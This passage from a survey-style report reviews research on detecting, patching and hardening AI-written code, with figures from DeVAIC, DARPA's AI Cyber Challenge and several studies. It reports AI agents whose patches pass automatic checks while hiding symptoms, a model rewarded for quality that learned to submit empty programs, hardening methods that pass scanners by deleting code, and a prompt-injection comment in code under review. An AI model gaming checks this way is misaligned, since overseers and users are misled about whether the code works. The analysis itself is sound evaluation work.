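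Data-flow analysis addresses that question. CodeQL turns the program into a database and runs queries on it. For an injection flaw, a query lists sources (where untrusted data enters), sinks (where the data could do harm) and sanitizers (functions that make the data safe), then looks for a path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitizer. In the unsafe greeting page, the source is `request.args.get`, which reads the visitor's name from the web address. The sink is `make_response`, which sends text containing the name to the browser. On the safe page, `escape` lies on the path, so CodeQL raises no alarm. PyT works similarly.

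This method can fail on a snippet even if its imports are present. If a function receives its input as a parameter and the snippet doesn't include the code that calls it, the path may have no recognisable source.

The full YAML example does call `yaml.load`, but the text it loads, an iPhone and the number 10, is hardcoded. No attacker can change it, so a data-flow analyzer would be right not to flag the program as written. Recent versions of the PyYAML library also require the programmer to choose a loader when calling `yaml.load`. The function is still a poor answer, because the user wanted to load data from a request.

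### From vulnerable samples to text-matching rules

DeVAIC treats code as plain text, so it needs neither a tree nor a source. Cotroneo and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They collected 240 vulnerable Python snippets from SecurityEval, a set of tasks for testing code generators, and from the Copilot scenarios of 2021. The snippets cover 35 CWE types in nine of the ten OWASP categories.
2. They replaced the names of variables and inputs with `var0`, `var1` and so on, so that different names would not hide a common structure.
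3. They compared every pair of snippets within each OWASP category and kept the pairs that were more than 50 per cent similar.
4. For each of these pairs, they extracted the longest sequence that appears in both snippets in the same order, allowing gaps.
5. They turned the common sequences into 85 rules, using regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text.

Two of the snippets look like this after the second step:

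```python
# Loads YAML from a web request
var0 = request.args.get(var1, var2)
var3 = yaml.load(var0)

# Puts a visitor's name on a web page
var0 = request.args.get(var1, var2)
var3 = make_response(var0)
```

With their original names, the snippets were about 37 per cent similar, too little for the third step. Standardizing the names raised this to 63 per cent. Both snippets pass a value from the web request directly to another function. The resulting rule searches for `request.args.get`, records which variable receives the result, and flags the code if that variable later appears as an argument in another call.

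Such a rule needs exceptions, because `escape(name)` is also a call with the variable in brackets. Programmers can also write the same flaw in several ways, so covering 35 types of flaw required 85 rules.

The YAML fragment triggers a simpler rule that looks for `yaml.load()`. The rule works without the import line, but it would also flag the harmless version with the constant.

DeVAIC takes about 0.16 seconds to scan a snippet. The time grows roughly with the square of the length, and a text of 6,892 tokens took 75 seconds. If that trend continued, a program ten times as long would take about two hours, so the tool suits snippets better than whole projects. De Luca reports an extension to C that covers 25 types of flaw.

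### DeVAIC's scores

For the test, Cotroneo and colleagues gave 125 requests to Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5. Three evaluators with security expertise read all 500 answers independently, disagreed on about 2 per cent, and settled those by discussion. They judged 271 snippets vulnerable. The researchers then compared DeVAIC with four analyzers and three language models, which they asked to act as vulnerability detectors:

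| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| Semgrep | 91% | 58% | 71% |
| Bandit | 84% | 62% | 72% |
| CodeQL | 85% | 39% | 54% |
| PyT | 96% | 9% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 85% | 67% | 75% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 76% | 74% |

DeVAIC's lead in this comparison comes mostly from its higher recall. Its ability to handle code without imports does not explain the lead, because the researchers added the missing imports before running the other analyzers. There are reasons to expect lower recall elsewhere. Of the 125 requests, 100 came from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, a collection based on the 2021 Copilot scenarios, and the same two sources supplied the vulnerable samples for DeVAIC's rules. The generated answers were new, but only the 25 Flask requests came from other sources.

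The evaluators found 35 types of vulnerability in the generated snippets, and DeVAIC has rules for 21 of them. But Cotroneo and colleagues credit it with detecting vulnerable snippets from 31 types. DeVAIC has no rule for at least ten of those, so it presumably got credit for them because many snippets had several flaws and an alarm about one counted for all. A developer who fixed only the flaw that triggered the alarm could leave the others in place. The 35 types also don't include some common flaws, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords.

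### What language models learn to recognise

A language model classifies code as vulnerable or safe without fixed rules. It can handle fragments and use information that analyzers don't, such as comments and the apparent purpose of a function, but nobody can look up which patterns it checks. Developers often fine-tune models on functions labelled vulnerable or safe, and a high score may mean only that the model has learned what vulnerable code tends to look like.

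In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prepared two datasets of C and C++ functions, with the same vulnerable functions but different safe ones. The safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones in the first dataset and patched versions of them in the second.

Models fine-tuned on the unrelated functions had F1 scores of 78 to 84 per cent on similar test data. When the researchers gave them patched functions, the models wrongly flagged 94 to 95 per cent as vulnerable. Their F1 scores were still 72 to 73 per cent, but a detector that called everything vulnerable would have scored about the same.

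However, the false-alarm rate may exaggerate the problem. Both tests drew their vulnerable functions from the same pool, so the models should have detected a similar share each time, but they detected 80 to 85 per cent in the first test and 97 per cent in the second. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, the second test may have included functions from the first training set. The models would then have flagged functions they had been trained on, along with the nearly identical patched versions.

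Fine-tuning on the patched pairs avoids this difficulty, because the researchers kept both functions in each pair on the same side of the split. The models still did poorly, flagging 57 to 78 per cent of vulnerable functions but also 46 to 68 per cent of patched ones. For each model, the two rates differed by only 5 to 11 percentage points.

The researchers also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning. Among models trained on unrelated functions, this cut the false alarm rate on patched code to between 40 and 65 per cent, but the share of real flaws found also fell, to between 46 and 69 per cent. The difference between the two rates grew only from 2–3 points to 3–6 points, so the models mostly raised fewer alarms overall and were not much better at recognising a fix. Reasoning did make them less sensitive to superficial changes. Renaming variables or adding code that never runs lowered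 F1 by 4 to 7 points without reasoning and by about one point at most with it.

All these results depend on noisy labels. The researchers say only that more than half the labels in each source dataset are accurate, and no model could score well against labels that are often wrong. The models were also far smaller than those used in commercial detectors in 2026.

### Tools that search whole codebases

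Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview in February 2026. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the tool traces how data moves between the parts of a project, then runs several checks on each finding to remove false alarms. The tool can't easily tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the live system, because that may depend on settings outside the code.

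OpenAI's Codex Security, which followed in March, tries to settle some of those cases by running the program. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the agent first writes a threat model, which the owner can correct, describing what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. It then searches for flaws and, where possible, tries to trigger them in an isolated environment before proposing a fix.

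In 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to code, and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says that false-positive rates fell by more than half during the trial but does not give the rates, so the fall could have been from 80 to 35 per cent or from 4 to 1. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that an earlier version of the tool found 92 per cent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. OpenAI chose those projects, and outsiders can't readily repeat the measurement. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company published the code of the command-line tool but kept access to the scanner restricted.

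Anthropic has published more detailed figures. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws that Claude models have found in open-source projects, and on 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, and the rest were false alarms. In May the confirmed share was 90.8 per cent of 1,900 findings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The two sets of figures imply that about 96 per cent of the findings reviewed since then were real.

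The 94.2 per cent figure may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after finding many duplicates.

A real flaw may also be less serious than the model's rating suggests. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical by May and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62 per cent) as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

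In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." The number of patches has since risen from 97 to 629. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that they haven't been altered. But outsiders still can't assess most of the findings themselves.

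Checking takes time, and maintainers have little to spare. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of a government contest for AI security tools, called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a faster service. Projects that sign up receive reports without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*.

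The dashboard has no figure for missed flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws these projects contain. Benchmarks give some idea of the proportion missed. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. However, CyberGym's standard task is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has described, because the model receives a description of the flaw and has to write an input that triggers it.

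### What a clean report is worth

Rohlf (2026) writes in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* that fixing even a critical vulnerability "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain". How much a clean report reveals depends on the detector's error rates and how common flaws were to begin with.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 generated programs, of which 400 are vulnerable. Its detector finds 60 per cent of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 27 per cent of the rest, the rates for the two analyzers in the CASE-Bench comparison:

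| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Safe | 162 | 438 | 600 |
| Total | 402 | 598 | 1,000 |

About 40 per cent of the alarms are false (162 of 402). A program chosen at random has a 40 per cent chance of being vulnerable before the scan. If it passes, the chance falls to about 27 per cent (160 of 598), which is still too high to justify skipping further checks.

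In general, if *p* is the share of programs that are vulnerable, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of safe programs that it flags, then

share of passed programs that are vulnerable = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Vulnerable before the scan | Alarms that are false | Passed programs that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
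| 10% | 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 75% | 13% | 62% |

A detector's precision depends on what share of the programs it scans are vulnerable, so a precision figure from one collection of code can't simply be carried over to another. When few programs are vulnerable, most alarms are false, but a clean report is usually correct. As the share of vulnerable programs rises, alarms become more reliable and clean reports become less so.

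If DeVAIC's published error rates held for the company's code, using it instead of the first detector would reduce the share of vulnerable programs among those that passed from 27 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent. Adding a second detector as weak as the first would reduce it to 17 per cent if the two made unrelated mistakes, but together they would flag 280 of the 600 safe programs.

Large programs are harder to clear of flaws because they can contain many. A detector with an 85 per cent chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, would find all ten flaws in a program only about one time in five, and an attacker may need only one that it missed. Rohlf suggests having a model identify code that a particular installation doesn't need, then removing that code or restricting access to it, which gives some protection against undiscovered flaws.

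### Whether a model can check its own code

Claude Security can now check GitHub pull requests automatically, as Smith (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*. A team that writes code with Claude can therefore have Claude review it before merging it.

Asking a model to review its own code for security flaws should help, because the original request usually doesn't mention security. A model that fails to use `yaml.safe_load` when writing a program may still flag the omission when asked to look for flaws. But if the model has no information about a permission check that the project requires, it may leave out the check and then approve the code without it.

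The available evidence is encouraging about detection but does not quite answer the question. *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) examined 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Static analyzers and manual review identified 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. When the researchers asked newer models to examine those files, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found 18 of 32.

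Those detection rates of around 80 per cent probably overstate the models' ability. The list of 56 flaws started from analyzer warnings, so it omits flaws that the analyzers missed, which may also be harder for a model to find. All 48 files contained a flaw, so the test could not measure how often the models would flag a safe file as vulnerable. The models also weren't really checking their own work, because older models had written the code and 25 of the flaws were in code that the developers had supplied.

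Belozerov and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assessed the security of their own programs. The models often classified vulnerable code as secure, and sometimes contradicted their own verdicts later. Siddiq and colleagues found that newer models also tend to be overconfident about the security of their own code.

A model's warning about its own code is more useful than its approval, because a person can investigate the warning or a program can try the attack. Approval cannot be tested in a comparable way, and an attacker may be able to influence it. CSIS warns of prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material under review as an instruction. For example, a borrowed file might contain a comment with an instruction to ignore the function below it.

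Using a different model to review code should help to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the code. Researchers could measure the benefit by having several models review their own and one another's programs, and using exploit tests to establish which programs are vulnerable.

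## PatchitPy, the AI Cyber Challenge and the patching of vulnerable code

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone changes the code. A good patch removes the vulnerability completely, keeps the program working as intended and adds no new vulnerabilities.

Meta (2025) gives an example from AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI-written security fixes. A C program copies text into a space for eight characters, and text that is too long runs past the end. The patch copies at most seven characters and adds the marker that ends the text. This prevents the crash but shortens the name "Alexander" to "Alexand". The program's owner might have preferred a larger space or an error message, and a test that only repeats the crash would accept any of these three fixes.

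A published repair rate therefore depends on how the researchers checked the patches. The easiest check is to rerun a static analyzer and see whether its warning is gone. Repeating the attack is a stronger check. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents attack and defend real systems, also requires the patched program to keep working. AutoPatchBench goes further by fuzzing the patched program and comparing its behaviour with that of a correct fix.

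### PatchitPy's substitutions

The Naples group's PatchitPy repairs Python code by matching text, much as DeVAIC's rules detect flaws. Altiero, Cotroneo and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Code Generation Through Automated Pattern-Based Patching*, built it for fragments as well as whole programs. According to De Luca, the method has five steps:

1. Collect vulnerable code.
2. Sort it by type of vulnerability.
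3. Write a safe version of each piece.
4. Extract the common pattern from the vulnerable versions and from the safe ones.
5. Compare the two patterns to find what only the safe one contains.

The last step supplies the patch. For the greeting page, the two patterns would look like this:

```python
# Vulnerable
var3 = make_response(var0)

# Safe
var3 = make_response(escape(var0))
```

Only the call to `escape` differs, so the tool would wrap the visitor's name in that call. For the YAML example, it would replace `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. In the Visual Studio Code editor, a programmer selects code, runs the analysis and gets a list of vulnerabilities with comments on the repairs. Clicking "Yes" applies the repairs.

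A fixed substitution is more predictable than a language model's rewrite of the function, but it can still break a program. The call to `escape` fails unless the program imports that function, and `yaml.safe_load` would break the rare program that needs to load Python objects. No substitution can supply a missing permission check, because the right permission differs between projects.

The researchers tested PatchitPy on code from three language models. De Luca reports that it detected vulnerable code with an F1 score of 93 per cent and an accuracy of 89 per cent, and had a repair rate of 80 per cent. If the two detection figures describe the same programs, at least about three quarters of them must have been vulnerable. Flagging every program would then have given an F1 score of about 85 per cent or more, so PatchitPy's score is only modestly better.

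The repair rate is harder to interpret because De Luca does not explain how the researchers judged a repair successful, or whether they ran the patched code. It is also unclear whether the rate is a share of all vulnerabilities or only of those the tool detected. If the tool repairs 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities it detects but misses one in ten, it repairs 72 per cent of the total. De Luca adds that the patches barely changed cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. This suggests that the code stayed readable, but does not show that it works.

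### The AI Cyber Challenge

PatchitPy leaves the final decision to a programmer, but the AI Cyber Challenge was for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities with no human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition over two years. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on software written in C and Java, including curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

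The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in the projects. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not have learned the answers in training. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the teams' combined results:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
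| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The 68 per cent is the share of all the planted vulnerabilities that were patched. One sentence of the announcement presents it as a share of those found, but that share would be 80 per cent. DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts still give the patched share as 61 per cent. A vulnerability counts as patched if any of the seven systems patched it, so the figures measure the teams' combined results and give little indication of what one system could do alone.

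The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java projects, while the six real vulnerabilities in C went unpatched.

DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost per task at about $152. The $152 covers any successful task, including finding an input that triggers a vulnerability or correctly judging an analyzer's warning, so it is not the cost of a patch alone. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted vulnerability they patched. This figure overstates the cost of patching, since the money also paid for the search and for seven teams to duplicate one another's work.

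To earn points, a patch had to stop the vulnerability and preserve the program's function. The organizers tested it against every team's triggering inputs, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. Patches earned up to six points and triggering inputs up to two. Systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score. Without this penalty, the team Theori would have finished second.

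### Patches that passed the automatic checks

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, tested how far automatic checks can be wrong. They gave the 63 planted vulnerabilities to two agents that each worked alone: Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent taken from the winning system, Team Atlanta's. Each agent received an input that triggered the vulnerability and had three runs to fix it. The researchers built each patched program, repeated the triggering input and ran the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed:

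| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Correct, according to the experts | 33 | 31 |
| Wrong despite passing | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, where a program could loop forever, the agents often added a limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another stopped a crash but removed a line that freed memory, so the program would use more and more memory.

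Claude Code's repair rate was 84 per cent according to the automatic checks alone, but 52 per cent according to the experts. The agents used models from 2025, so the error rates may not hold for newer ones. The gap between the checks and the experts' verdict matters more than the rates themselves, because a stronger model can also write a patch that passes the tests for the wrong reason.

The best complete systems did better than these single agents. Team Atlanta had a patch accuracy of 84 per cent, and Trail of Bits, which came second in the competition, had 79 per cent. Shellphish had 100 per cent, partly because it filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission. Two other teams had accuracies below a third, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two projects. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which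 was part of Team Atlanta, but the accuracy figures come from the official competition records.

Systems often failed for reasons other than an inability to write patches. Under laboratory conditions, the two simple agents patched nine of the 20 planted vulnerabilities that the finalists had failed to patch. Compiling Wireshark's test programs took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Zhang and colleagues also counted 25 real vulnerabilities, more than DARPA had announced, and the teams patched 12 of them.

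### Patches by newer models

All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems are designed for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, which many small teams don't have. Commercial tools such as OpenAI's Codex Security now do the same work and propose fixes for a person to review.

A 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password suggests that this review is still necessary. The researchers had two leading models patch newly disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in the mail server Exim, whose fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* defines success as closing every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The company had expected a success rate above 67 per cent.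 noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for 6,080 patches:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability, behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Failed to fix it, or added a new one | 53.9% |

Repeating only the known attacks would have given a success rate of at least 46 per cent. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* adds that more than a third of the apparent fixes were fragile and did not solve the whole problem.

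The models' success rate rose to 65 per cent with good guidance and fell to about 15 per cent when the guidance was wrong. A detector's report is a form of guidance, so an inaccurate report may be worse than no report.

1Password's 26 per cent is the share of individual patches that were good, while the 68 per cent in DARPA's final is the share of vulnerabilities that at least one system patched. If each attempt had an independent 26 per cent chance of success, five attempts would include at least one good patch 78 per cent of the time. A project's owner would still have to identify the good one, and attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent. 1Password also used far fewer vulnerabilities than DARPA, and its results varied widely between them, so another selection could give quite a different average.

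### Warnings while the model writes

A tool can interrupt the model as soon as it writes a suspicious line, instead of patching the finished program. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested two ways to do this. In both, the analyzer Semgrep checks the code after each new line if the partial program is valid Python. If Semgrep reports a warning, the tool stops the model, deletes the faulty code, gives the model the warning and has it continue.

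The first method, Comment, puts the warning into the program as a comment beginning "I will avoid this issue". The second, Steering, puts the warning and a recommended fix into the prompt, with an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alarm returns, Steering deletes everything and starts again, because a model that has imported an unsafe library tends to use it. The tool gives up after five interruptions.

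The researchers used three models and three sets of Python tasks. They measured security separately from the analyzer that gave the warnings. Steering worked best with the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

| Tasks | Working, without Steering | Working, with it | Working and secure, without Steering | Working and secure, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 96.3% | 82.2% | 52.5% | 64.4% |
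| SecEvalPlus | 82.6% | 81.7% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| BaxBench (Python) | 65.9% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 28.6% |

The improvement is statistically significant on RiskyPy but not on SecEvalPlus. RiskyPy also suits the method unusually well, because its creators kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. Even on RiskyPy, more programs stopped working. A language model classified the RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure, and two human experts who labelled 50 of them agreed on only 33. The model's labels matched each expert's slightly more often than the experts' labels matched each other, so the model was about as good as a single expert, but the right answer was often unclear.

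Other methods achieved similar gains. In FDSP, the model rewrites the finished program until Bandit reports no problems. FDSP reached 66.2 per cent on RiskyPy, but the model had to write almost ten times as much text as it did without guidance, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. Steering took slightly longer, though, because it ran the analyzer after every line. Having the model criticize and rewrite its own work without an analyzer reached 63.5 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from rechecking the code.

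On SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit flagged between 4.2 and 5.6 per cent of the programs that worked but were insecure, depending on the model, so the model rarely had a warning to act on. Even if the model had repaired every flagged program, at least 94 per cent of the insecure ones would have remained insecure.

A different problem on BaxBench was what Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance, in which models follow a security warning at the expense of the task. The benchmark's tests and attacks reach each program from outside its container, so the task requires the server to listen on `0.0.0.0`, which accepts connections from other machines. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a server that ought to be private. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule raised an alarm and the unguided program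 had worked.

Because the attacks could not reach these servers either, the share of DeepSeek's programs that an attack broke into fell from 32.1 to 22.2 per cent with Steering. The share that were both working and secure also fell, by ten percentage points. Human programmers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the program intact.

The two older Qwen2.5 models showed no significant improvement on any set of tasks. They did fairly well when the fix was to swap one XML library for another, but often broke the program when they had to restructure it. When warned about `eval`, the function that ran visitors' text as code in BaxBench's calculator, the larger Qwen model fixed the problem in 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23. DeepSeek fixed it in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. The models differ in age and maker as well as ability, so the comparison can't establish why DeepSeek did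 better.

Lunghi and colleagues recommend giving the model only warnings that have a clear, local fix and filtering out those that contradict the task. They also suggest letting the model contest a warning by citing the part of the specification that requires the flagged behaviour.

Their results also count against using the same analyzer to both guide and grade a model. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and raised no alarm rose significantly in all 12 comparisons between guided and unguided code, but the independent measure of security confirmed a gain in only two.

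In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested a repair process on four Claude models. Each model wrote a program, a separate model reviewed it, and the first model revised it. The number of CodeQL and Bandit findings fell by 9 to 54 per cent. When the model was also given the analyzers' findings, the number fell by 29 to 69 per cent, but the same analyzers were used to judge the result, and nobody tested whether the programs still worked. Even by this favourable measure, the revision introduced at least one new type of finding in 15 to 22 per cent of cases.

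### New vulnerabilities in fixes for ordinary bugs

Most patches in everyday development fix bugs unrelated to security, but these patches can introduce vulnerabilities too. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such vulnerabilities in AI-written patches for the more than 20,000 problems in the full SWE-bench collection. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the files before and after each patch. If at least two analyzers found something new in the same file, one of the researchers inspected it by hand.

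| Author of the patches | Problems in the set | New vulnerabilities | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |

In one case, the problem report asked for stronger password protection in a project that already used a good method. Llama added a check based on MD5, an old algorithm that lets an attacker who steals the stored passwords test guesses very quickly. A functional test would pass, because the right password still worked.

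Llama introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers, but on only 0.6 per cent of the problems. The developers' patches had also been reviewed before their projects accepted them, whereas Llama's were first drafts. GPT-5.4 nano, a newer model, was close to the developers on the smaller set, but counts of three and two are too small to establish that they are equally safe.

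The figures for OpenHands, an agent that can run commands and rewrite files freely, depend heavily on a few cases. Three problems account for 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities, and one of its patches was more than 500,000 lines long. Vulnerable patches in general tended to change more files. Most of Llama's vulnerable patches came from bug reports that lacked code examples, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the bug.

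All these counts are probably too low. Requiring two analyzers to agree removes many false alarms, but it also discards vulnerabilities that only one detects, and the SecEvalPlus results show that such tools can miss many vulnerabilities. However, the researchers assumed that an attacker could reach any function they inspected, so they may have counted some harmless code.

### How AI-written security fixes fare in review

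A patch normally needs a maintainer's approval before it enters a project. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) began with 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects by August 2025. They searched for security terms and then checked the matches with a language model, which left 675 pull requests that concerned security. Maintainers had merged 52.4 per cent of these and closed 32.4 per cent without merging, and the rest were still open.

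Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4 per cent), the change added at least one new finding. More than a third of all the findings concerned inefficient regular expressions, which an attacker may be able to exploit by supplying text that takes a very long time to match. Command injection came next, with 13 per cent. Nobody tested the findings with actual attacks, so some are likely to be false alarms.

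The reviewers did not reliably stop the flawed changes. They rejected the pull request with the most findings (109) but merged many of the others. They also rejected changes for reasons unrelated to security, such as missing tests or inactivity on the request. A maintainer's decision to merge or reject a security fix is therefore weak evidence of whether the fix is sound.

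## Making the generator write safer code, and what re-testing found

Hardening tries to make the model's first draft more secure, so that there are fewer vulnerabilities to detect, patch or catch in review. It does this by changing the prompt, the model or the way the model picks words. In the greeting page example, hardening would succeed if the model escaped the visitor's name even though the user hadn't asked for secure code.

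Researchers who developed several hardening methods reported large gains with few drawbacks. When other researchers re-tested the methods, they found that many of the programs counted as secure no longer did what they were meant to do.

### Instructions, prefixes, training and constraints

The simplest method is to add a security instruction to the prompt. In self-critique, a more elaborate method, the model writes a program, checks it for security problems and rewrites it. Both can be used with any model, but the model may not follow the instruction or may apply it badly.

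*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduces SVEN, a method that replaces the written instruction with numbers. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. SVEN places extra lists of numbers, called a prefix, ahead of the request, and these don't correspond to any words. Training uses vulnerable functions and their repaired versions to adjust only the prefix, not the model. The prefix affects every token of the program because earlier parts of a text influence later ones. SVEN has one prefix that steers the model towards secure code and another that steers it towards vulnerable code, and a user can attach or remove either.

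He, Vero and colleagues (2024) changed the model itself in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. Their method, SafeCoder, adds pairs of secure and insecure programs to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Training then raises the probability of the secure version and lowers that of the insecure one. On 60 test scenarios, the tuned models wrote secure code about 90 per cent of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than models tuned without the pairs. The researchers found no loss on general tests of programming and knowledge, and called the result "security-for-free".

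In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely, so the model doesn't need a correct program to copy. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first teach the model security rules. They give it a task and the few rules that apply, since listing all 943 CWE types would be impractical, and have it reason its way to an answer. They train the model on the reasoning that led to verified answers, and then apply reinforcement learning.

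The choice of reward matters. Kadam describes a model that researchers rewarded only for code quality, which learned to submit empty programs and comments. A single score for a whole program is also imprecise when the secure and vulnerable versions differ by one call to `escape`, so Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward individual tokens in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*.

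Constrained decoding restricts which tokens a model can choose as it writes code, and it needs no training. Fu and colleagues look for a program to which the model assigns a high probability and that also meets constraints based on common secure coding practice. A constraint for a C program might require the function `snprintf`, which limits how much text the program writes. For the greeting page, it might require `escape`. Someone has to know which constraint fits the task and be able to express it in tokens. The method probably couldn't address a missing permission check, and neither can PatchitPy's substitutions.

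### Gains that came from deleting code

The developers of these methods usually measured security and function on separate tasks, so useless programs could count as secure. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) measured both on the same programs. The study tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds nothing wrong with the resulting code.

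In one task, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to write a program that created files, each containing a random number. Without constrained decoding, its program worked but had a path flaw. With constrained decoding, it wrote only the import lines and the function's opening line, so the scanners found no vulnerability.

This was common. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, the same model had written working but insecure programs for 146 tasks. Dai and colleagues counted how many of these each method turned into programs that passed the scanners and failed the functional tests, then read them to see what had gone wrong:

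| Method | Became "secure" but broken | Of these, vulnerable code simply removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 of 146 | 75% |
| PromSec | 63 of 146 | 92% |
| Constrained decoding | 31 of 146 | 68% |
| SafeCoder | 20 of 146 | 60% |

Some of the other broken programs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. The methods also broke many programs that had been both working and secure. SVEN broke 59 per cent of such programs.

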